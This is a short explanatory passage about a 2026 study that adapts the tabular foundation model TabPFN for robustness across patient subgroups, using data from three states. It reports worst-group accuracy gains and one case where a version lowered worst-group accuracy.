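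Robust training can be added to a broadly trained model if the hospital is worried about particular groups of patients. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tests this with the foundation model TabPFN on data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. In transfers between states, the model's accuracy on the worst-off group averaged 64.2%. Two versions of the method raised this to 68.3% and 76.9%, with little change in overall accuracy. But the first version lowered the worst-off group's accuracy by 5.4 points in the transfer from Massachusetts to Michigan, so the hospital should check each group separately before using the adapted model.
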